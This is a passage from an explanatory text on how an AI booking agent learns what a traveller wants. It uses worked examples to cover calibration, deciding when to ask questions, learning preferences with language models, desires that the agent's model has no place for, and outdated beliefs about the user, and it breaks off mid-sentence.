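An agent's calibration is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, the agent records each prediction and how confident it is before it learns the outcome. It then groups the predictions by confidence and works out what fraction of each group was right.

Suppose the agent predicted before each of ten trips whether price or time would matter more to the user, and she corrected it whenever it was wrong.

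| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The agent was 81% confident on average but right only 60% of the time. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and success in each group, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 0.21.

Ten predictions are a small sample, but the first row is still good reason to suspect overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated agent would get two or more of those six wrong only about 3% of the time. The second row gives almost no evidence either way, because such an agent would more than half the time get at most two of those four right.

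An overconfident agent stops asking questions too early. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that price matters most to the user, and is about to buy the cheap, non-refundable flight. It calculates an expected loss of 0.05 × 8, or 0.4, which is less than the burden of 0.5 for asking a question, so it buys. If the beliefs it holds with 95% confidence are right only two times in three, the expected loss is actually about 2.67, and asking a question she would answer reliably would have had a net gain of about 2.17. An underconfident agent asks questions it doesn't need to.

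The agent can correct itself by treating its 0.95 as 0.67 until it has better evidence. If it logs her choices instead of her corrections, it should record how likely she is to choose the flight, rather than its belief about what she wants. With β = 0.25, even an agent that was certain price mattered most to her should predict the cheap flight with only 0.82 confidence. Corrections can also mislead the agent, because it will count a poor booking as a success if she doesn't notice the problem or can't be bothered to complain.

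An agent that said 0.6 before every one of these trips would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't have shown which trips to ask her about. Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration from *sensitivity*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The *Brier score* reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The overconfident agent scores 0.29, worse than the 0.24 it would have got by always saying 0.6. If it had said 0.67 and 0.50 for the two groups, it would have scored 0.23.

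Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a general limit on how much miscalibrated probabilities can worsen decisions about when to defer. In his setting, a small language model estimates its chance of success while writing an answer, and hands the task to a stronger model if the estimate is too low. If the model hands over at the point where both options have the same expected loss, using a faulty estimate adds at most the loss from a mistake multiplied by the average gap between the estimate and the correct probability. For the ticket, the limit is 8 × 0.28, or about 2.27, slightly more than the 2.17 that the overconfident agent loses.

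Shaikh's main evidence comes from a simulation. He took 30% of the cases in which the small model would fail and gave them the same signals as cases in which it would succeed. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases in which the model asked for help fell from 47% to 37%. He also ran one small test with real models, but it didn't examine the effect of calibration.

### How well language models learn what a traveller wants

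A language model has no explicit b(θ) or β, so researchers have to infer its beliefs about a user from what it does. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) adapts a flight-booking task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022). In the original task, the agent uses what a user says to learn how much weight she puts on features such as price and carrier. In the new version, it sees only which flights she chooses.

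Each simulated user gives departure time, duration, number of stops and price a separate weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. This makes 624 possible users (5⁴ − 1), leaving out the one who is indifferent to everything. A user scores a flight by multiplying every feature by its weight and adding the results, and always chooses the flight with the highest score. In each of five rounds, the language model recommends one of three flights and then receives the user's choice. After every round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights.

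The Bayesian Assistant is a program written for comparison. It first gives all 624 accounts of the user the same probability, then rules out those that don't fit her choices. It recommends a flight using the average weights of the accounts that remain. Its assumptions match the simulated users exactly, so it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Its recommendations were right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

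The language models did much worse. After five rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 51% of the time and GPT-4.1 Mini 42%. People who played the assistant for a subset of 48 users reached 47%. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weights model, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. Neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds made much difference.

Qiu and colleagues then trained small models in two ways. One copy of Gemma learned from the users' actual choices and reached 61%. Another learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds, and reached 76%. Qiu and colleagues had expected the wrong guesses to help, because copying them would teach a model to stay uncertain when it had little evidence. The skill also carried over to choosing hotels, where the second copy scored 66% and the untrained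 model 37%.

All the systems did worse on the choices of 500 real people than the trained models had done with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always fit their stated preferences. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant now did better than the Assistant itself. The Assistant in effect assumes that users always choose the option that best fits their preferences (an infinite β), so a single careless choice can make it permanently rule out the correct description of a user's preferences.

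The untrained models did surprisingly well with real people from the start, but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how predictable most people's preferences are. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. Such an assistant could have a good record across all its customers and still keep failing a traveller whose employer pays for her tickets. The problem wouldn't show in its overall record, so it needs a separate record for each user, or at least for each kind of user.

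The language models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or those trained to reason at length, would benefit from the same teaching.

### Stated confidence, agreement and trained predictors

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked at this in the models from Qiu's team. They compared how evenly each model spread its probability over the three flights with how evenly the Bayesian Assistant did. The correlation was 0.61 for the copy of Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses and 0.30 for the one trained on correct answers. The first copy also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability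 of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last.

The models also put more probability on the flight they ranked highest than the Assistant did on its own top choice. The size of this gap depends on the β that the researchers used to turn the Assistant's expected utilities into probabilities, so it may not mean the models were overconfident. A proper test of calibration would compare the models' probabilities with how often the models were right.

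That test needs a number for the agent's confidence, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the model. Qiu and colleagues had users ask questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", then calculated the best flight from the answers. With the untrained Gemma, this flight was right 48% of the time, against 37% when the model picked a flight directly. The two methods gave the same flight only 46% of the time, so the model's picks often didn't match its answers about the user's preferences. Training on the Assistant's guesses raised this agreement to 81%.

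The same training raised the accuracy of direct picks by Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model, from 37% to 68%. But flights calculated from its stated beliefs were right only 36% of the time, barely better than chance. Judging Qwen by its stated beliefs about the user would therefore suggest that it had learned almost nothing.

Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it answers, and count how many answers agree. If eight of the ten recommend the same flight, the agent sets its confidence at 0.8. This works even without access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes ten times as much computation. It also measures only consistency, which can come from bias as easily as from knowledge of the user. A model biased towards the cheapest flight may recommend it all ten times, giving a confidence of 1.0 even for a traveller it has no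 information about.

The agent can also use a predictor that has learned from past cases how signals inside the model relate to the truth. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal numbers. They used the probes to estimate the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user, then calculated the best flight from those estimates. For the copy of Gemma trained on correct answers, this flight matched the Assistant's choice 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own recommendations, which suggests that this copy had learned more about the user than it used. For the copy trained on the Assistant's guesses, the figures were 86% and 84%.

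Tsvilodub and colleagues confirmed this by changing the internal numbers to represent different beliefs. The copy trained on guesses mostly changed its recommendations when it should have, scoring 0.77, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The other copy scored only 0.52, so a probe can detect a belief that has little effect on what the model does.

Probes also need access to the model's internals and examples with known answers. Here the Assistant supplied exact probabilities, which no one has for real travellers. A flight assistant would have to train its predictor on its own log of choices and corrections, with enough entries to set some aside for testing.

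### Learners that can say "I don't know"

In the flight task, the assistant had to recommend a flight in every round, even when it knew nothing about the user. In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh studied a framework called *KWIK*, in which a learner facing a new case must either make a prediction or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it sees the outcome and can learn from it.

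The framework requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction the learner ever makes is within ε of the truth, where δ and ε are small numbers chosen in advance. This rules out guessing when the learner doesn't know. The framework also limits how many times the learner can answer "I don't know". The limit depends on δ, ε and the size of the hypothesis space, but not on the number or order of the cases. Without this limit, a learner could meet the first requirement by never making a prediction.

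Qiu's 624 simulated users are a simple example, if we ignore ties between flights. A KWIK learner keeps a list of the accounts that fit the user's choices so far. When it sees three new flights, it checks which one the user would choose under each remaining account. If the choice is the same under every account, it predicts that flight. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and watches her choose, which rules out at least one account. It can therefore say "I don't know" at most 623 times, and it never makes a wrong prediction. In practice the number would be far lower, since most choices rule out many accounts.

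This standard is stricter than calibration. A calibrated agent that is 90% sure may be wrong one time in ten, while this learner gives no answer while even one account disagrees. It is therefore slow to commit, especially when people are inconsistent. Suppose an agent wants to know how often a traveller would pay extra for a direct flight, to within 0.1 (ε) and with a 5% risk of error (δ). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one, observing ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) choices is enough, which is 185 here. Someone who flies ten times a year would take more than 18 years to make that many. Like a fixed confidence threshold, the learner also ignores the stakes.

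The guarantee assumes that the truth is in the learner's hypothesis space. If no account on the list includes the user's wheelchair, they may all predict that she'll choose a connection she can't make, and the learner will confidently predict it too. The truth must also stay the same during learning, and the outcomes the learner sees must depend on it in the way the learner assumes. The list method assumes that she always chooses her favourite flight, so one slip can permanently remove the true account. The versions for noisy choices tolerate slips, but only if the noise is of the kind they assume.

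### When the user is wrong about the agent

A user can also mislead an agent without making a slip. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, point out that people decide what to ask for in light of what they expect the agent to do, and they may be wrong about that.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller wrote "cheap" because she thinks the agent buys business-class tickets unless told otherwise. Earlier, the agent assumed that travellers who care most about time write "cheap" only two times in ten, so the word raised its belief that she cares most about price from 0.5 to 0.8. But if travellers who care most about time also want to avoid business class, they might write it seven times in ten. The belief should then rise only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.53.

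A lower β would make the agent more cautious about every choice, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Random slips tend to cancel out over many requests, while a mistaken belief about the agent pushes all her requests in the same direction. The agent could tell from its log that it was overconfident about her, but not why.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's own example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor, and the user wants good ones but hasn't said so. The user gives the robot a plan to climb a ladder, fetch the good leaves from the cupboard and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders and so can't follow the plan. The plan is still evidence of what the user wants.

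Their method has the robot work out what would happen if the user's beliefs about it were true. The plan would end with tea made from good leaves and a ladder by the cupboard. The user's real goal must include what they asked for, and can't include anything beyond this imagined outcome. If the robot can bring about the whole outcome in its own way, it does so without asking which parts matter. If it can't, it asks about one detail at a time, starting with those that should help most in settling whether it can achieve the goal. It asks whether the user would mind if a particular detail were missing, rather than whether tea is all they want, because people leave out what they take for granted, such as that tea contains water.

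A traveller might ask for one ticket to Madrid and another from Madrid to Lisbon because she thinks the agent can't search for connections. An agent that took the request literally would conclude that she wants to stop in Madrid. An agent using this method would notice that her plan also gets her to Lisbon on Friday, find a direct flight that arrives the same day, and ask whether she would mind skipping Madrid.

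Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, comparing it with asking about every detail. In 13 of them, the method needed no questions because the robot could achieve everything the user expected. It avoided few questions in problems about stacking blocks; in one case it asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7. No people took part, and the researchers created the users' mistaken beliefs by deleting random facts from a description of the robot's abilities.

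The method also assumes that the robot knows exactly what the user believes about it. A flight-booking assistant would have to infer a user's beliefs about it from the same few words it uses to infer her desires, and "cheap" could be evidence of either. The assistant could make the word easier to interpret by telling her beforehand that it books economy class unless she asks for something else.

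## Checking completeness: detecting desires the model has no place for

An agent that keeps a record of its predictions may find that it is often wrong about a user without knowing why. One possible reason is that she wants something the agent has never considered. The agent can't discover this by applying Bayes' rule, which can make it certain of one account of what she wants when every account it is considering is wrong.

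### Certainty among wrong accounts

Suppose a traveller uses a wheelchair and needs about two hours to change planes. The agent considers only two possibilities, that she cares most about price or that she cares most about travel time. Before each of five trips, it shows her three flights. The cheapest and the fastest each have a 35-minute connection, and the third is slower, with a two-hour connection. She picks the slower flight every time.

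The table gives the utility of each flight under each account. The last column is the chance that she picks the slow flight under the Boltzmann model with β = 2.

| | Cheapest | Fastest | Slow | Chance of picking the slow flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price matters most | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Time matters most | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.016 |

Her choice is unlikely under either account, but it is 6.7 times as likely if price matters most. Over five trips, that ratio grows to more than 13,000 to 1. If the agent started by giving each account a probability of 0.5, it is now over 99.99% sure that price matters most to her. It calculates a negligible expected loss from buying the cheapest ticket, so it has no reason to ask her anything, and it buys a ticket with a connection she can't make.

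Even under the best account, that price mattered most, the chance of all five choices was about 1 in 73,000. If she had picked flights at random, it would have been 1 in 243. This poor fit was a warning, but it doesn't show in the final beliefs because Bayes' rule rescales them to sum to 1.

### Estimating β along with the desires

The agent can recover the warning if it estimates β, the reliability of her choices, instead of treating it as known. If some account fits her, her choices will look reliable under that account. If none does, they will look random under all of them, and the agent's estimate of β will fall. The agent can work this out as follows:

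1. It lists every combination of an account and a value of β. With two accounts and the values 0, 1 and 2, there are six combinations, and it gives each a probability of 1/6.
2. It calculates how likely her five choices are under each combination.
3. It updates its beliefs in the combinations by Bayes' rule.
4. For each account, it finds the most probable β. If this is below a chosen threshold for every account, it raises a flag.

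Take the price account, which fits her best. With β = 0, she picks each flight with probability 1/3. With β = 2, she picks the slow flight with probability 1 / (e² + 2), or 0.107. The ratio is 3.13 for one choice and 3.13⁵ for five, so β = 0 explains her choices about 300 times better than β = 2. These are the agent's beliefs after the update:

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price matters most | 0.474 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
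| Time matters most | 0.474 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The agent now gives β = 0 a probability of about 0.95. It gives only a 0.525 probability that price matters most, compared with more than 0.9999 when β was fixed at 2. So the agent has noticed that it doesn't understand her, and has avoided drawing a false conclusion from choices it can't explain.

The agent has to fix the scale of the utilities before it compares values of β across accounts, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

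### Learning less from what the agent can't explain

This method comes from robotics. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied people who correct a robot arm by pushing it while it works. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup, and a woman pushes it away from her body, which happens to lower it a little. A feature is a measurable property that may matter to someone, such as the price of a flight. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, so an ordinary learning method would conclude that she wants the cup nearer the table.

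Bobu and colleagues had the robot consider how efficient the push was. Let u be the push, and let u* be the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The estimate is:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and ‖u‖ is the strength of the push. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down, so u and u* are nearly equal and β̂ is large. The woman pushed mostly sideways, so a much gentler push would have lowered the arm just as far, and β̂ is small. The robot uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the correction concerned something it knows about, and it changes its beliefs less when that probability is lower.

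They first had 12 people each make deliberate corrections to a moving arm. Afterwards they analyzed the same pushes with and without the corrected feature in the robot's model. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the model included the feature. Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two of the four tasks, the robot's model lacked the feature they were trying to correct, either the cup's height or its angle. In those two, the new method brought the arm significantly closer to the desired motion than a method that learned fully from every push. The other two tasks showed no significant difference.

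The participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at finishing the task or at understanding what they wanted. We should expect this, because the method stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what its model is missing.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole task. Twelve people moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for the efficiency of the motion and for the distances to the table and to a laptop, and it considered nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

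When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct account. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot spread its belief over all the accounts and settled on the lowest values of β.

The robot did less well in two other cases. In one, which used a different starting position, some of the people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the other, the robot's model included the right feature, closeness to the table, but people found it hard to demonstrate this feature as the robot measured it. They lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately. A single demonstration left the robot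 unsure, but all twelve together led it to the right explanation.

A flight assistant could easily make the first kind of mistake. If the slow flight with the long connection were also the cheapest, the wheelchair user's choices would fit the price account perfectly, and β would stay high. Bobu and colleagues consider this the most serious limit of their method. It gets worse as the hypothesis space grows, because a larger space is more likely to contain a wrong account that fits limited data. The remedy is more varied evidence. If the agent also sees her choose on routes where long connections cost extra, the price account will stop fitting.

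They also acknowledge that an agent can't tell from a low β alone whether it is missing a desire or has the wrong model of how people behave. A traveller who picks flights carelessly produces a low β even if the agent has considered everything she wants. The pattern in the choices the agent failed to predict can help somewhat. A careless traveller would sometimes pick each of the three flights. The wheelchair user picked the one with the long connection five times out of five, which is unlikely if she were choosing at random. But she could also be making the same mistake every time.

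### From a warning to a new feature

Once the agent knows something is missing, it has to find out what. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person for *feature traces* when its estimate of β falls below a threshold. To teach it about the laptop, she places the robot's arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from several directions and heights.

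Each trace is an ordered list of positions, and the feature should get weaker from each position to the next. Every pair of positions therefore gives a comparison, so a trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, yields 741. A small neural network learns a feature that fits these comparisons, allowing for some mistakes. The robot adds the new feature to its model with a weight of zero, then goes back to the correction it couldn't explain and uses it to adjust the weight.

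They compared this with a standard method that learns everything from demonstrations of the whole task. On three tasks with a real arm, feature traces gave a more accurate picture of what the person wanted, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were nearly as accurate as those taught by experts, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, all twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who interrupts a robot because its motion makes her uncomfortable may not know which feature is causing her discomfort, or how to demonstrate comfort.

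For a flight assistant, a trace could be a list of connections that the traveller ranks from impossible to easy. The assistant might then notice that the hard ones involve short layovers, long walks or a bus between terminals. The traveller would still have to realize that connections are the problem.

Language models offer a shortcut, because they can guess at a missing desire from a single sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, describes a system called FLEX that works from spoken or written complaints. Suppose the traveller writes, "I can't make a 35-minute connection." Translated to flights, FLEX would work like this:

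1. A language model decides whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as the time available between flights, and writes code to calculate it.
2. It looks for the purpose behind the complaint and broadens the features to match. The new feature might come to cover long walks and stairs as well.
3. It checks each feature in turn and removes those that seem irrelevant.

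The system then learns from demonstrations, as before, how much the remaining features matter. FLEX was tested on seven simple navigation problems, scored from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Asking the same language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99, with the lowest score on the problem that only required adding a feature. The 12 participants in a separate study thought FLEX understood their intent significantly better than either of the two methods they compared it with.

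These tests suited a language model's common sense because the researchers chose preferences in advance that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from tissues. They acknowledge that the approach fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a designer is most likely to have left out. The first step also needs a complaint to start from, and it returns only a yes or a no, so an assistant couldn't weigh its uncertainty about the answer against the price of a ticket. An agent could combine the two approaches by tracking β to notice when a silent user's choices make no sense, then asking a language model what might explain them.

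### Desire, inattention or mistake

A user model can also have a place for a desire but no useful evidence about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. Perhaps the distance doesn't matter to her, or perhaps she is too busy with the cup to think about it.

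They replaced the single β with a separate one for each feature:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ))

Here τ is the demonstration, φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over the demonstration, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably she attends to it. Only the product βᵢ · θᵢ affects the prediction, so if it is near zero, the demonstrations can't show whether θᵢ or βᵢ is small.

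The robot therefore looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It names these features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it learns from the demonstrations, it gives each set a high β only for the features it believes the person was attending to.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the robot's learned objective improved by an average of 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the robot named the feature. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The researchers always gave the robot the correct feature, so this study tested only the request. They tested detection in simulation.

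*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes how to use the same kind of detection to correct the robot's beliefs and to choose which comparisons to show the person. Both papers assume a list of candidate features, so neither method would discover a desire that isn't on the list.

The ambiguity between θᵢ and βᵢ is a small case of a general problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which represents her desires, and a *planner* p, which turns desires into behaviour and includes all her habits and errors. If π is what she would do in every possible situation, any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π is an explanation of her behaviour.

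Many pairs fit, including absurd ones. The traveller who always picks the slow flight may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what she does. She may have no desires and act purely from habit. Or she may want the opposite of what a rational person with her behaviour would want, and always choose the worst option by her own standards. Observing more of her behaviour could not rule out any of these explanations, since each predicts all of it.

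Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't reject such explanations for being more complex than sensible ones, if complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Any sensible explanation of her behaviour already contains everything a computer needs to work out what she will do, so adding a short instruction, such as "reward whatever she does", turns it into the first absurd explanation. The simplest absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible one is probably longer in practice, because it has to specify both what she wants and how she falls short of it, which is more than her behaviour alone reveals.

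This shows that learning what a person wants requires assumptions about how desires relate to behaviour, which observation can't supply. It doesn't show that such learning is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One is the Boltzmann model's assumption that people are at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one. Merker and colleagues add the assumption that people attend to a feature once the robot has named it. An agent might also assume that people usually give their real reasons, or that a booking someone cancels within the hour was a mistake.

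People often make assumptions like these about each other, and most are reasonable. But they can be wrong about a particular user, and the agent may not be able to tell. If the wheelchair user explains that she needs time to change planes, that settles the question only if the agent believes her.

### What people leave unsaid

All these methods start from behaviour that the agent can't explain, or from a complaint. A different approach is to look for what the user would have thought too obvious to mention. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. He also wants to see the city centre, but he doesn't say so because he doesn't know there is a metro and thinks he'll walk through the centre on any route. If the agent sends him by metro, he'll reach the museum without seeing the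 centre.

They call a situation a *bottleneck* if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. The centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's picture of the city but not in the agent's. The agent can therefore search for unstated goals among the bottlenecks in the user's picture of the world. Like Mechergui and Sreedharan, who worked backwards from a plan the user had given, they attribute the omission to a difference between what the user and the agent believe. Here the user gives only a goal, and the agent doesn't have to know exactly what he believes:

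1. The agent collects possible versions of the user's beliefs about what actions lead to what.
2. In each version, it tests every situation by looking for a path to the goal that avoids it. If there is none, the situation is a bottleneck and a candidate for an unstated goal.
3. It checks which candidates it can actually achieve, separately and together.
4. If it can achieve all of them in one plan, it does so without asking.
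5. Otherwise it asks about the candidates it can't achieve under any plan, and then about those that conflict with each other. It stops when it has a plan that includes every remaining candidate, or when it knows that no plan can include all the goals the user has confirmed.

Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about the unachievable candidates first never increases the expected number of questions. If the user wants one of them, no acceptable plan exists and the agent can stop. If he doesn't, the agent has only asked a question it would have had to ask eventually.

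In simulated worlds with 64 locations, the method needed 3.2 questions on average in three of the four types of world, compared with 11.6 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. In the fourth type, both needed 3.2. The calculation took more than five minutes, even in worlds this small.

They also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single question about a critical bottleneck. About 69% said they would buy the second. The preference was clearer for a tour guide, where the first robot asked 22 questions, than for an office assistant, where it asked five. The office assistant result wasn't statistically significant. Participants picked the answers that matched the best plan only 68% of the time, which is a problem for a method that assumes users always answer correctly.

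The fourth step could lead a flight assistant to book the wrong flight. Suppose a traveller believes that every route to Lisbon goes through Madrid, and the assistant knows of a direct flight. Because the assistant can get her to both cities, it will book the connection without asking. This is right if she was looking forward to lunch with her sister in Madrid, but not if she considers the stop a nuisance. The method treats every candidate desire as worth achieving if possible, and doesn't account for the drawbacks to her. It also can't detect a desire she left unstated for another reason, such as embarrassment or the assumption that the assistant already knew about her wheelchair.

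### Making room for a new possibility

If the agent discovers that mobility might matter, it has to raise the new account's probability from zero, which Bayes' rule can't do, and its beliefs must still sum to 1. Philosophers and economists call this discovery *growing awareness*. They call the earlier condition, in which the agent had never considered mobility, *unawareness*. It differs from being uncertain about price and time, which the agent has considered.

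The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When someone becomes aware of new possibilities, the old ones should keep their probabilities relative to each other:

P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the agent gives price a probability of 0.8 and time 0.2, then discovers mobility and gives it 0.3. The other two accounts share the remaining 0.7 in the old ratio of four to one, so price gets 0.56 and time gets 0.14. If the agent later learns that mobility isn't an issue, Bayes' rule scales the other two back up in proportion, and price returns to 0.56 / 0.7, or 0.8. The name comes from the discovery step, which resembles Bayes' rule run backwards because it scales the existing accounts down in proportion.

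The rule leaves open how much probability the new account should get, so the 0.3 has to come from somewhere else. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also argue that the ratio itself should sometimes change. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone points out that they might be planning a surprise party for you. This hadn't occurred to you, and it makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, even though you had already considered both.

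The same can happen with flights. Suppose the agent first thought the traveller was equally likely to care most about price or about time. She then turned down a fast flight with a short connection. The agent thought people would do this with probability 0.8 if they cared most about price and 0.2 if they cared most about time, so it came to believe with probability 0.8 that she cared most about price. Now it realizes that she might have trouble changing planes, and gives this a prior probability of 0.5. A traveller with that difficulty would turn down the flight with probability 0.8 whether she cared most about price or time.

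If the agent reinterprets the refusal, it now averages 0.2 and 0.8 to get a probability of 0.5 that someone who cares most about time would refuse. Its belief that price matters most falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. Because the refusal now has another explanation, the ratio of its belief in price to its belief in time falls from 4 to 1.6, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 4.

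So an agent should keep a record of what the user did, as well as the beliefs it drew from those actions. If it had stored only the 0.8, it could not reconsider. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* similarly returns to the original correction after learning a new feature.

### What past surprises suggest

An agent can prepare for a desire it hasn't thought of by reserving some probability for a *catch-all*, the possibility that none of its accounts is true. But a catch-all makes no definite prediction, so the agent can't easily update its probability. The β = 0 column in the earlier example is a crude substitute. It predicts every choice equally, and gains probability when all the definite accounts predict badly.

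The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people can have good inductive reasons to believe there are possibilities they haven't considered, because they have discovered such possibilities before. Steele and Stefánsson observe that although each discovery is a surprise, people seem to learn which kinds of situation tend to bring surprises. An agent could learn this from its records too.

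An agent can estimate how likely it is to meet a desire its model lacks by using a formula I. J. Good published in 1953. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose the agent has asked a traveller what decided her choice on each of 40 trips. She named price for 15 trips, time for 12, the number of stops for eight and the seat for two. A visa, a cello and a sprained ankle each decided one trip. The chance that something new will decide her next trip is therefore about 3/40, or 7.5%.

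The agent can use this figure to decide whether to ask an open question, such as whether anything about the trip is unusual. If an unforeseen desire would make a non-refundable ticket worth 8 units less to her, the expected loss is 0.6. A question that burdens her by 0.5 could then be barely worthwhile, if she would almost always remember to mention the problem. If the ticket is refundable and the loss would be one unit, the expected loss is 0.075, and the agent should book without asking.

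The estimate is reliable only if the next trip resembles the earlier ones. The agent would learn little from forty business trips about her first holiday with a baby, so it should keep separate records for different kinds of trip. The estimate will also be too low if she doesn't report what went wrong.

With a short record, the formula can easily give zero, which is too confident. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula, adds one imaginary surprise and one imaginary trip without a surprise to the record. After ten trips with no surprises, it gives a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of a surprise on the next trip.

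## Checking currency: noticing that the user has changed

An outdated belief about the user looks the same in storage as a current one, so the agent has to tell them apart by how long ago it formed each belief and what the user has done and said since.

### Four explanations for a belief that no longer fits

Suppose the assistant has two-year-old notes on the Lisbon traveller. According to the notes, she likes early flights, leaves from the northern airport, wants low fares and prefers one stop. The assistant books a trip that matches all four notes, and she cancels it. Any of the notes could be the problem, each for a different reason.

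| What happened | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Her desire changed | She used to like early flights and now hates getting up for them | Replace the belief |
| Her circumstances changed | She still wants the nearest airport, but she has moved south | Keep the desire and work out the nearest airport again |
| Her desire applied only in one context | She wanted low fares for holidays, and this is a work trip | Keep the belief and record when it applies |
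| Storage distorted the record | She accepted one stop if it saved a lot of money, and the note became "prefers one stop" | Go back to what she said |

She has changed only in the first two cases. If the agent mistakes a difference in context for a change in her, it will replace "low fares" with "short journeys" after the work trip, then overspend on her next holiday. If it has stored the name of her airport but not her reason for choosing it, it can't work out which airport she would choose when she moves.

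### How fast beliefs go out of date

The age of a belief is the easiest warning sign to use, because the agent needs no new evidence from the user. Suppose a preference has a chance h of changing each month. The probability that it has lasted t months is:

p(t) = (1 − h)^t

If h is 3%, the preference still holds after a year with probability 0.97¹², or about 0.69.

Let L be the loss from acting on a stale belief and c the burden of asking about it. Asking pays once (1 − p(t)) · L is greater than c, which is the value-of-information test with time as the only source of doubt. The agent reaches this point after:

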